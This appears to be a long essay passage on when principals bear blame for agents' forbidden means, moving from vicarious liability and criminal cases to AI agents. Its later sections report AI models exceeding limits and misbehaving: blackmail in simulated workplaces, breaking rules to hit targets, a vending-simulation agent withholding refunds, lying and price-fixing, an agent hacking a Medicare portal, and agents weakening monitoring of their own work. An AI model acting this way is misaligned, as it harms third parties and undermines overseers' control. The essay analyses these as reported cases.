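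In June 2026, the Privy Council applied the same test in *The Estate of Claudia Edwards Bethel v Attorney General of The Bahamas* and reached the opposite result. An immigration officer took Mrs Bethel from a detention centre, kept her overnight and raped her twice. Millar, in *BXB applied by Privy Council*, points out that their only relationship came from her detention. The next day, the officer told the police that she was still under arrest.

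The government's lawyer had argued that letting the officer take her away broke protocol, because there was no female officer. The judges replied that if a breach of protocol were enough to free an employer from liability, employers would write more protocols to escape it. This is a good reason not to let a ban decide who pays, but it does not show that an employer who meant the ban deserves blame when somebody breaks it. Langtry holds that rules limit what an agent does on the principal's behalf unless they are "dead letters", but a court deciding who should compensate a victim may also disregard rules that the principal meant.

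These cases also show that the wrongdoer's purpose matters less than *Limpus* suggests. The warden and the immigration officer acted only for their own purposes. In a 2020 case, however, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published his colleagues' payroll data in revenge against the company, and the UK Supreme Court relied on his motive in holding that Morrisons was not liable. The employers in *Lister* and *Bethel* had put the wrongdoer in charge of the person he harmed, so they could not reasonably call his crimes a private matter.

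### Employees, contractors and priests

In a note in *The Ethics of Shareholding* about compensating the people Beryl injured, Langtry supposes that she was Alice's employee "rather than a contractor, say". He doesn't explain why this should matter, but English law makes much the same distinction.

In June 2026 the Court of Appeal decided a claim by Mr Burger. Two bouncers had restrained him outside a Wetherspoons pub so forcefully that they dislocated his hip. They worked for a security firm that the pub company had hired. 39 Essex Chambers' *Vicarious Liability Continues to Attract Judicial Commentary at the Highest Level* (2026) explains that the pub company was not liable, because the firm was an independent contractor and the pub had not in effect taken over as the bouncers' employer. The firm had gone into liquidation, so it was unlikely to pay him.

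Control can also matter at this stage. In December 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the Scottish Government could not be vicariously liable for assaults allegedly committed by a sheriff, a type of Scottish judge. One reason, according to Compass Chambers' *X (Appellant) v The Lord Advocate (Respondent)* (2025), is that the government has no control over how sheriffs do their judicial work.

Australian law limits vicarious liability more strictly. In *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), a priest had sexually abused a child while carrying out pastoral duties as a representative of his diocese. He was neither its employee nor, in law, its agent. The lower courts had held the diocese vicariously liable, but the High Court of Australia refused to extend this liability to relationships akin to employment. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead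 End Down Under* (2025), courts in England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore all allow the extension.

Australian courts have their own version of the second stage. As *Vicarious Liability in the UK Supreme Court and High Court of Australia* explains, they ask whether the employer gave the employee a special role, and whether the apparent performance of that role provided the "occasion" for the wrong.

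A priest and a salaried teacher may have the same power over a child, and a bishop may supervise them equally well or badly. If vicarious liability measured the institution's blame, it would be very odd for liability to depend on whether the wrongdoer had an employment contract. The distinction is easier to defend as a rule about who should bear a loss, though it can still be hard on someone like Mr Burger.

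### Why an employer should pay

In a 2012 case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, Lord Phillips gave five reasons for making employers pay. An employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf, probably as part of its business. The employer created the risk by assigning the work and had some control over the employee. Lord Reed later said that money and control were of limited importance. In *BXB*, Lord Burrows reduced the justification to one idea, that an organisation that benefits from a person's work should bear the cost of wrongs committed in the course of it.

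The second reason does not contradict Langtry, because Lord Phillips was describing the activity that led to the wrong, not the wrong itself. The bus driver was driving on the company's behalf even if he did not obstruct the other bus on its behalf. A company that sends out hundreds of buses every day can expect a few drivers to misbehave, even if it forbids this on their cards. Since the company collects the fares, it seems fairer for it to pay for the accidents than for the victims to do so.

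This argument has a weakness, since the pub benefited from the bouncers' work just as the bus company benefited from its driver's. The usual answer is that a contractor runs its own business, collects a fee and can buy insurance. That answer is less convincing if the contractor goes bankrupt.

At most, the argument supports compensation. An insurer can pay damages for an employer who has no reason to feel guilty, and Lord Burrows stressed that such an employer has not itself committed the wrong. Langtry's view that Alice can leave Beryl to pay the speeding fine follows, because a fine is meant to punish the person who sped rather than to compensate for a loss.

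### Careless principals

Unlike vicarious liability, a claim of negligence depends on something the principal did wrong. Under section 7.05 of the American Law Institute's Third *Restatement*, a principal may be liable for harm caused by carelessness in choosing, training, keeping or supervising an agent. The agent need not be an employee. If the pub had hired a security firm that it knew had injured several customers, Mr Burger could have sued over that choice even though the bouncers worked for the firm.

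The carelessness has to be relevant to the wrong. If the sister knew that her brother was always late, she may have been foolish to send him, but she had no warning of fraud. If she knew about his convictions, she could have sent someone else or handled the sale herself. She would deserve blame for exposing buyers to a known cheat, and might well owe them compensation. But it would be misleading to say that she had defrauded anyone, because she was careless about the risk that he would deceive buyers and did not intend it.

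The same issue arises when a principal supervises an agent after appointing him. A company may sincerely ban racing and then ignore every report of a collision. The company is to blame for ignoring the reports even if the drivers never learn of this and the ban therefore still limits their authority. So a principal who wants to avoid blame has to do more than keep her prohibitions in force.

How thoroughly a principal should check an agent before hiring depends on the danger. Someone who hires a decorator need not ring his last six customers, but a school that hires a warden for a boarding house ought to check thoroughly, because a mistake could ruin a child's life. Carelessness seldom justifies punishment unless it is gross or a statute makes it an offence.

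### Deadlines that only speeding can meet

A principal who gives an agent a reason to use a means that was ruled out does worse than one who only fails to stop the agent. Suppose a restaurant promises delivery within thirty minutes, forbids its drivers to speed and docks their pay when they are late. Nobody at the restaurant has checked the driving times, and two villages in the delivery area are thirty-five minutes away at the speed limit.

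If the manager never worked out the distances, the ban may be sincere, and a driver who speeds to reach those villages in time does so on her own account. But the restaurant still lacks a complete defence, because the manager is to blame for setting a deadline without checking whether anyone could meet it lawfully.

The manager also wrongs the driver, who has to choose between losing money and endangering people. She should refuse to speed and tell him about the villages, and she is still to blame if she does neither. But he is more to blame than a manager who merely hired badly, because he made speeding profitable. His blame increases if he keeps the deadline after receiving complaints about it, or punishes drivers for reporting it.

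The pizza chain Domino's faced this kind of complaint. In December 1993 a St Louis jury awarded nearly $79 million, mostly in punitive damages, to a woman hit by a Domino's driver who had run a red light. Within days, Domino's dropped its thirty-minute delivery guarantee. Its president, Thomas Monaghan, said the public had come to see the guarantee as unsafe but the facts did not support this. If he was right, the guarantee was not to blame for the driver's recklessness. But if the guarantee did encourage reckless driving, an instruction to drive safely would have been a weak defence, because the company had also given its drivers a reason to ignore it.

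### Punishing a company for failing to prevent fraud

American federal courts sometimes punish companies for crimes their employees committed against instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to an association that worked to attract conventions to the city. The threat broke both competition law and company policy, and the hotel's manager had told him not to take part. The appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction because the agent had acted within the scope of his job, and a company could be guilty even if its employee disobeyed instructions.

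Criminal punishment expresses condemnation as well as costing money, so it is harder to justify than vicarious liability. If Hilton did all it reasonably could to stop its purchasing agent, it is unclear what the company did to deserve a conviction. Hilton benefited from his work, but that is a reason to make it compensate the supplier rather than convict it.

The UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud is a better answer to this objection. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the offence, which came into force on 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations, meaning those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. An organisation commits the offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits a fraud listed in the Act, intending to benefit the organisation or the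 clients the associate serves on its behalf. Prosecutors need not show that any director ordered the fraud or knew about it.

The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. Suppose a salesman at a large chain of car dealers winds back odometers to raise the cars' prices. To avoid liability, the chain has to show that it took reasonable precautions, such as comparing each reading with the car's service history. Showing that he had no authority to do it is not enough, and a sentence in the staff handbook probably wouldn't be either. The government's guidance also tells organisations to assess the risk of fraud, including whether bonuses or commission give staff a motive for it.

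This makes the new offence more like a rule against carelessness than a form of vicarious liability. But the resemblance is imperfect because the organisation has to prove that its precautions were reasonable, so a company that took proper care but kept poor records could be convicted without deserving it. Parliament may have thought this acceptable because the penalty is a fine, and because a large company can usually document its precautions far more easily than a prosecutor can prove they were missing.

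The offence resembles the purpose test from *Limpus* in one respect, since the fraudster must intend to benefit the organisation or those it serves. The organisation is not guilty if it is the intended victim. The employer could therefore be prosecuted if the salesman cheats buyers to increase its sales, but not if he only steals from the till.

### Foreseeing a crime

A careless principal may never have thought about the wrong, but some principals foresee it and go ahead anyway. Criminal courts once treated this as a kind of authorisation. In *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), three men with knives entered a flat in Hong Kong to commit a robbery, and a man who lived there with his wife died of stab wounds. The Privy Council upheld all three murder convictions. Sir Robin Cooke explained that an accomplice who foresees a crime as a possible incident of the joint venture is guilty of it if he takes part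 anyway. He said the principle depended on contemplation or on "authorisation, which may be express but is more usually implied".

Foreseeing violence is different from authorising it. Suppose two burglars agree that nobody will get hurt, and both mean it. One knows that the other has a temper and might hit a householder who wakes up. He hopes this will not happen, but goes ahead. He has foreseen violence that their agreement expressly excluded. Under the rule in *Chan Wing-Siu*, he could still be guilty of murder if his partner killed someone with the necessary intention and he had foreseen that this might happen.

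The UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Mohammed Hirsi had stabbed a man to death in a house in Leicester while Ameen Jogee stood at the door with a bottle and urged him on. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foresight is evidence of that intention, sometimes very strong evidence, but it isn't enough by itself. The judges said that foresight can also be evidence of authorisation, but that a court cannot automatically infer authorisation from the fact that someone continued with one crime while foreseeing another.

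One reason was that they thought *Chan Wing-Siu* rested on a misreading of earlier cases. Another was that the old rule, oddly, required a less guilty state of mind of the person further from the killing. The man with the knife was guilty of murder only if he intended to kill or cause serious injury, but his companion could be guilty of it merely for foreseeing that he might do so.

The judges also recognised that an intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who carry guns may hope not to fire them, but still intend to shoot if somebody resists. A principal could have the same attitude to a means she has ruled out. A manager may hope that her negotiator will win a contract honestly, but be willing for him to pay a bribe if he can't. She has lifted the exclusion if she has let him know this, but not if she has only suspected that he might pay one.

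Later in 2016, the High Court of Australia and Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal declined to follow *Jogee* and kept the older rule. Its defenders say the companion is at fault for joining a dangerous criminal venture knowing what it might lead to. That is a good reason to blame and punish him for something, but it doesn't show that he authorised the killing or that murder is the right conviction. English law still allows a conviction for manslaughter if a reasonable person would have realised that the crime he joined might cause some injury. At Jogee's retrial, a jury cleared him of murder and found him guilty of manslaughter.

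Ordinary principals are usually doing something lawful, so foreseeing that an agent might use means they ruled out counts less against them. A pharmacist may send urgent medicine with the only driver available, knowing that he sometimes speeds and begging him not to. She has a good reason to take the risk, and she has not accepted the speeding. If she sent shampoo with the same driver, we could fairly blame her for the added danger because she would have no such reason.

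### Provoking a crime without authorising it

Some people want a crime to happen but take care never to ask for it. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that they can be fully to blame for it without having authorised anything. In his main example, Testimony, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

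Stringer has not appointed Omar to do anything, and Omar is not acting for him. Atenasio, who bases this kind of responsibility on authorisation, would say that only Omar is responsible for the killing itself. Blomberg compares Testimony with a second case, Lone Killer, in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself. In each case Stringer's plan has an 80 per cent chance of success. The argument runs roughly as follows:

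1. People can be to blame for what they directly control, such as moving a finger or speaking.
2. If they are to blame for such a movement because they meant it to cause some harm, and it causes that harm in roughly the way they expected, they are also to blame for the harm and for bringing it about.
3. Stringer moved his finger in one case and spoke in the other, each time meaning to cause Mouzone's death, and each time his plan worked.
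4. So he can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases.

Stringer and Omar are both fully to blame, and each man's blame depends on his own attitude. If Omar killed Mouzone with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer would not be to blame for the cruelty. The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck, which some philosophers reject.

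The main objection is that Stringer controls a gun much better than he controls Omar. Omar might go home if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house, but a bullet would keep going once fired. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that an agent is responsible for a result only if his behaviour is its most robust cause, roughly the one that would still have produced it in the widest range of circumstances. In Testimony, that cause is more likely to be Omar's own intention than anything Stringer did.

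Blomberg replies that some people are very predictable, and that a murderer may use a fragile method. Someone who kills with a chain of pulleys and falling weights is still a murderer, even if a slight draught could have ruined the plan. This reply seems right about fragility but is less satisfying about Omar's freedom, because pulleys don't make decisions. Still, Omar's decision explains why he is to blame, and it is hard to see why it should make Stringer less to blame, since Stringer was counting on it.

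A principal can exploit an exclusion in the same way. A landlord tells his caretaker never to threaten tenants, and the caretaker believes him. The landlord then mentions, truthfully, that the tenant in flat 3 once put the caretaker's brother in hospital, hoping that the caretaker will frighten the man into leaving. The caretaker does so out of anger, not on the landlord's behalf, and as far as he knows the ban still applies. But if Blomberg is right, the landlord is as much to blame for the threats as if he had made them himself.

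Under what Blomberg calls the autonomy doctrine in Anglo-American criminal law, Omar's free choice breaks the link between Stringer's words and the death. Blomberg thinks Stringer would escape legal liability everywhere, but that may be too broad. In England, section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, intending to encourage or assist it, and a prosecutor could at least argue that Stringer did this.

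Blomberg's argument for full blame relies on Stringer's intention to have Mouzone killed. If Stringer had told Omar the truth out of pity, without thinking about what Omar might do, he would at most have been careless. Blomberg accepts that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can also be partly to blame for it.

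## AI agents acting for users

An AI agent is software that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision, for example by searching websites, writing programs, sending emails and paying for things. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. He asks whether this instruction carries implicit limits, and who should be liable if the agent does harm.

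A user who asks a human trader to make a million dollars has not asked him to sell counterfeit handbags or post fake reviews. If he sold counterfeits, he would exceed his authority, and the brand's owner could sue him. Nobody can sue or punish an AI agent. If the limits on the user's request also protect her from liability for the counterfeits, the brand's owner has to seek a remedy from the business that supplied the agent or the company that trained its model.

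### Filling in an incomplete instruction

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares implied authority with what computer scientists call an incomplete objective, a stated goal that doesn't rule out actions the program's designers would hate. The law deals with this gap by holding agents to the limits they could reasonably understand and penalising those who overstep. AI companies deal with it mainly through training. They show a model examples of good responses, then adjust it using ratings of its own responses, until it tends to fill in what the user left out of a request.

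An AI agent can't be penalized for exceeding its authority the way a human agent can. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery, and the agent spends $150. A human agent might have to pay the extra $50 himself. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the user bears the cost unless a company refunds it.

Riedl and Desai expect training to make it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless goal will adopt a plan that overtly hurts the user or anyone else. They are less confident in agents' everyday judgement, and mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Whether that was extravagant depends on circumstances the bot may not have considered, such as a shortage caused by bird flu.

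AI agents also interpret instructions less consistently than human assistants do. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), an agent may behave differently when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Suppose an agent sells a car honestly when the owner writes "sell my car" but hides its faults when she writes "get my car sold". She has granted the same authority both times. We should therefore judge the agent's authority by what a competent human assistant with the same information would have understood, not by what the system inferred. Otherwise, a software defect could expand the authority she granted.

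### Agent or tool

The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement* says that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, and treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by nearly every American state, uses the term "electronic agent" and allows such programs to make contracts that no human has reviewed, but its official commentary calls them tools with no will of their own.

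Desai and Riedl think that AI agents are "fundamentally software", and that lawmakers should use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, without applying it directly. Engineers can block some of an AI agent's actions, whereas an employer controls staff with pay and the threat of dismissal. Much online trade passes through APIs, the fixed channels through which programs send each other requests, and a shop's API can reject an agent's order for a thousand pizzas. Gabison and Xian add that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and that current AI systems cannot genuinely do so.

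The case against treating AI agents as tools is that they decide how to act. Kolt points out that they have the features that made agency law necessary, since they use discretion, know things that their principals don't, and can pass work on to other agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes AI agents from older web bots, which copied thousands of pages for the companies that ran them. An AI agent can instead negotiate and make purchases that its user was already entitled to make in person. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a middle position. They call AI systems "risky agents without intentions", and argue that the law should hold them to objective standards of conduct and make people and companies pay when the systems fall short.

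Users would not necessarily be better off if their software counted as an agent rather than a tool. A principal can argue that an agent's act went beyond the authority she gave, and a user could not argue this about a tool, which has no authority to exceed. But people do not answer for everything their tools do. If a car's brakes fail without warning, we blame the manufacturer or the garage unless the driver had reason to suspect a fault. If the software were treated as a tool, the question would be about the user's own care and intentions instead of the authority she gave.

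Treating an AI system as an agent may also leave nobody liable for what it does. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes the founder of a new company who sets three AI agents to work without supervision. One copies material from websites, perhaps against their terms of use. Another borrows ideas from patents, and the third writes forecasts for investors that may be fraudulently optimistic. A human employee who did these things might commit a civil wrong or a crime, and the company might be vicariously liable. But vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee, and software owes no legal duties that it could breach, so the founder might escape liability.

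Langtry's account of acting on someone's behalf requires the agent to act because of the authority the principal gave, whatever the agent is called. Kolt's retail agent starts trading because the user told it to, and would stop if she cancelled the task, so we can say that it trades on her behalf without deciding whether it has beliefs or can make promises. When Beryl speeds against Alice's wishes, however, she acts on her own behalf and can pay the fine. An AI agent cannot act on its own behalf, so an implicit exclusion can clear the user of blame but cannot pass that blame to the software. Someone else may have been careless in building or supplying the agent, but sometimes nobody was, and we must then allocate the loss without a wrongdoer.

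### Who sets the unspoken limits

At least three parties give an AI agent instructions. The user makes a request, the business that sells the service has usually given the agent standing instructions that the user never sees, and the company that trained the model has shaped how it responds to both. In an example from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys her an expensive plane ticket to Japan. According to the paper, several parties could have prevented this, beginning with the company that trained the model.

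OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

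In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and reports that the rules have different strengths. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root-level" rule, such as those on breaking applicable laws. Users can override a "user-level" rule, but only explicitly. Context alone can override a guideline. This resembles Langtry's account, in which explicit words cancel some exclusions and hints cancel others, except that OpenAI does not let users cancel the most serious ones.

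The revision moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so an agent should avoid unintended damage unless the user explicitly says it need not. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. The new text also requires a model to follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and to check with the user when she might not endorse a request on reflection. It forbids a model from evading a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, an agent that may not hack a website may not ask another agent to hack it.

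The same document warns models against replacing the user's judgement with their own, and against treating a prediction of what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This fits the view that Carl's secret wish for a flood did not authorise one. A system that has read years of a user's messages might predict her secret wishes very accurately, but she has not asked it to act on them.

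Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what its principals have asked for and authorised, and "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for harm that nobody instructed it to cause, reasoning that a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, Anthropic tells it to be wary of concluding that a safeguard does not apply, and says that it may report that it cannot do the task as specified. A human agent whose authority has lapsed because only excluded means remain should likewise report that the task cannot be done as specified.

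The companies' models do not always behave as the companies say they want in these documents. OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against more than 100 statements about how models should behave. It used one AI model to write test questions and others to judge the answers, and found gaps in consistency of up to 20 per cent.

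A company's rule about what its model may do is different from a limit on what the user asked for. If a user orders a forgery and the model produces it in breach of OpenAI's Model Spec, she cannot use the breach as a defence, because she ordered the forgery. But a published rule can help a user who said nothing about methods, since it gives her a reason to expect the agent to stay within the law.

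Users can also set explicit limits. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously and take on ongoing responsibilities. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give these agents goals and define what they may do without asking. This leaves fewer limits implicit, though it cannot make them all explicit.

Some limits on an agent's authority come from third parties. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for users. Pattison and colleagues report that when the court granted a preliminary injunction, it moved towards a rule under which such an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the platform. Only the user appoints the agent to act for her, because the platform's authorisation just lets it enter the site. Pattison and colleagues argue that a user who may enter a site herself should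 normally be able to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms.

An agent's access can also exceed its authority. Blycha and colleagues observe that the systems used to identify agents and let them into databases cannot establish under what legal authority an agent is acting. For example, giving an agent the password to the whole accounts folder does not show that anyone wanted it to read the payroll.

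### Agents that refuse to break the law

A human employee has a reason to refuse an illegal order, because he could go to prison for following it. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agency law has always relied on this deterrent. It assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, which makes it harder for principals to profit from crimes committed through others. An AI system that obeyed its user without fear of punishment would be what the paper calls an "AI henchman".

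They therefore propose that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the user. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that they would also let the law impose duties directly on AI agents without granting the agents rights. In Kolt's story of the founder, the agent itself would then have breached a legal duty. Courts could hold people and companies liable after an unlawful act, and in dangerous settings, especially government, regulators could require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it.

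Hernandez Delgado finds the legal half of this proposal realistic. Spanish law already allows authorities to fine some bodies that are not legal persons, such as investment funds, and British unit trusts are similar. A regulator could require an AI agent's operator to set money aside and take any fines from that money. Software cannot be sued under current law. Legislators could change that, but the money would still come from people.

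She is much more doubtful about the technical half. She argues first that an agent may learn to appear law-abiding during testing and behave differently later. She cites Anthropic experiments in which models in simulated workplaces resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts, often despite explicit prohibitions. Her second objection is that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must work out what each law is for. That takes moral and social judgement, so the proposal would raise the same disputes about values it was meant to avoid.

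The first objection applies to any rule that a company tries to train into a model, including a rule against cruelty. It is a good argument for monitoring agents after release, as Hernandez Delgado recommends, but not for choosing a different rule. The second objection is right about difficult cases, but many of the acts that worry people are easy to judge. An agent does not need a theory of fraud law's purpose to know that it should not invent an invoice.

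Requiring agents to obey the law would also rule out only some of the means that a grant of authority excludes. It would not stop an agent from befriending a lonely widower to get his painting cheaply, which may be lawful, or from paying $31 for eggs. An agent that treated every law as equally binding would refuse to let the builder's van stop on a double yellow line. O'Keefe's proposal is best suited to serious crimes, which users should not be able to authorize and where a mistake would hurt someone who never agreed to the risk.

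### When people state only a goal

Acting through another person makes it easier to profit from dishonesty without asking for it, and acting through an AI system seems to have a similar effect. In the 2025 *Nature* paper *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues described 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned them more money. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules for it, choosing its training data, or turning a dial between accuracy and profit.

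About 95 per cent of people who reported for themselves were honest, as were roughly three-quarters of those who had to write explicit rules. But when people only had to set a goal on a dial, which let them ask for money without writing down a lie, more than 84 per cent asked for at least some cheating.

In most cases, they had still asked for the lie. The machine could increase their profit only by misreporting the die, as anyone could see with a moment's thought. Under Langtry's rule for necessary means, people who knowingly request a result that only cheating can produce have authorised the cheating. They had just avoided describing it, like the developer who told her fixer not to explain how he would empty the building. Kolt's user is in a different position because people sometimes make a million dollars honestly.

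In later experiments in the series, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either humans or language models to carry out. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the models complied in most cases, but most of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. Among the warnings tested, general appeals to ethics had little effect, and an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, placed in the user's own request, worked best. Those models are now old, but the finding about how people used the dial does not depend on the models' ability.

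AI agents can also cheat when nobody has asked them to. In December 2025, Miles Li and colleagues released a benchmark of what they call outcome-driven constraint violations. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent works through several steps towards a performance target and could do better by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the instructions push the agent to break the rule, so breaking it would be obedience. In the other, only the target gives the agent a reason to break it.

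The researchers tested 12 leading models. Violation rates ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, and nine of the 12 models fell between 30 and 50 per cent. When later asked to assess what they had done, the models often recognised it as unethical. This makes it harder to argue that such systems could not have been expected to understand the unstated limits.

The two versions also help separate the responsibility of the person giving the instructions from that of the people who made the system. If an agent falsifies records because a manager demanded a result that the manager and honest staff knew was impossible, the manager has lifted the exclusion. If it falsifies them merely to raise a score, and its user had no reason to expect this, the fault lies in its training or deployment. All 12 models faced the same scenarios, so the wide range of results suggests that training makes a large difference.

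Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has them run a simulated vending machine for a year and instructs them in the prompt to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and deliberately not sent it, and had lied to suppliers about its other offers. In a version with several competing machines, it organised price-fixing.

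The prompt alone, like the sales director's original call to do whatever it takes, does not seem to authorise price-fixing. However, the agent had no real customers to cheat, and Andon Labs saw signs that it had detected this. Bankrupting friends in a board game is not wrong, but an agent may mistake a real task for a game. A root-level rule in OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

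### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent caused effects of this kind outside a simulation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

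OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the government agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the email for a day and a half. The team wrote that an OpenAI model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and that the model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence, the team wrote, that the model had seen patients' records.

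The government made the breach public on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In its email, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own model and offered to brief the agency, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the agency's system. OpenAI thus acknowledged what its agent did without accepting blame for it.

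A request to research medical spending plainly does not cover breaking into a government server. If OpenAI's staff had sent a human researcher who did this, they could say that he exceeded his authority, and the police would want to question him. OpenAI can also say that it never asked for the agent's intrusion. But OpenAI had trained the model itself, so there was no separate supplier to share the blame, and it had run the model without the usual safeguards. A monitoring system could have detected the agent's failed attempt on the first institution and stopped the agent before it reached the second.

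OpenAI is responsible for the breach because it ran a capable, unrestrained agent on the open internet without watching it closely enough, much as a company is at fault if it sends out a driver without checking whether he can drive. OpenAI would be responsible even if its instructions had expressly forbidden hacking. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

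### What the law says now

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make users liable for everything their agents do, because a defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

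The effect of AB 316 on a user who says she never authorised what the agent did is less clear. The law seems to forbid this defence if she means only that the software chose the method by itself. She can still argue that she took reasonable care, because she gave a sensible instruction to a well-regarded product and had no reason to expect a crime.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate him. The customer had no way of knowing which parts of the website to believe, and the airline could have corrected the chatbot.

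American courts are also considering whether companies that supply AI tools can be agents of the businesses that use them. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as the agent of the employers who used it. Treating the company, rather than its software, as the agent avoids the problem of an agent that cannot be sued and places responsibility with a business that knows how its product works.

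Product liability can extend to the companies that supply an agent. In the United States, a person injured by a defective product can sue any business that helped supply it, usually without having to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian explain that many scholars favour this approach for AI because users are poorly placed to find defects in an agent and usually cannot repair them, whereas the company that built it can. Developers reply that they cannot predict what customers will do with a general-purpose system. Gabison and Xian think developers and customers should divide the risk by contract once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable by default.

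The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether such a product was defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The rules mainly cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a trader who lost money because an agent lied to him would need another kind of claim.

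A user or business that employs an AI agent can still be liable for the user's or business's own carelessness. Gabison and Xian apply the rules about choosing and supervising human agents to AI agents. A business should investigate an AI agent before giving it a risky task, and should watch it more closely when a mistake would be serious. If the agent brings in other AI agents and chooses badly, Gabison and Xian suggest treating this as a failure of supervision, because the human did not choose those agents.

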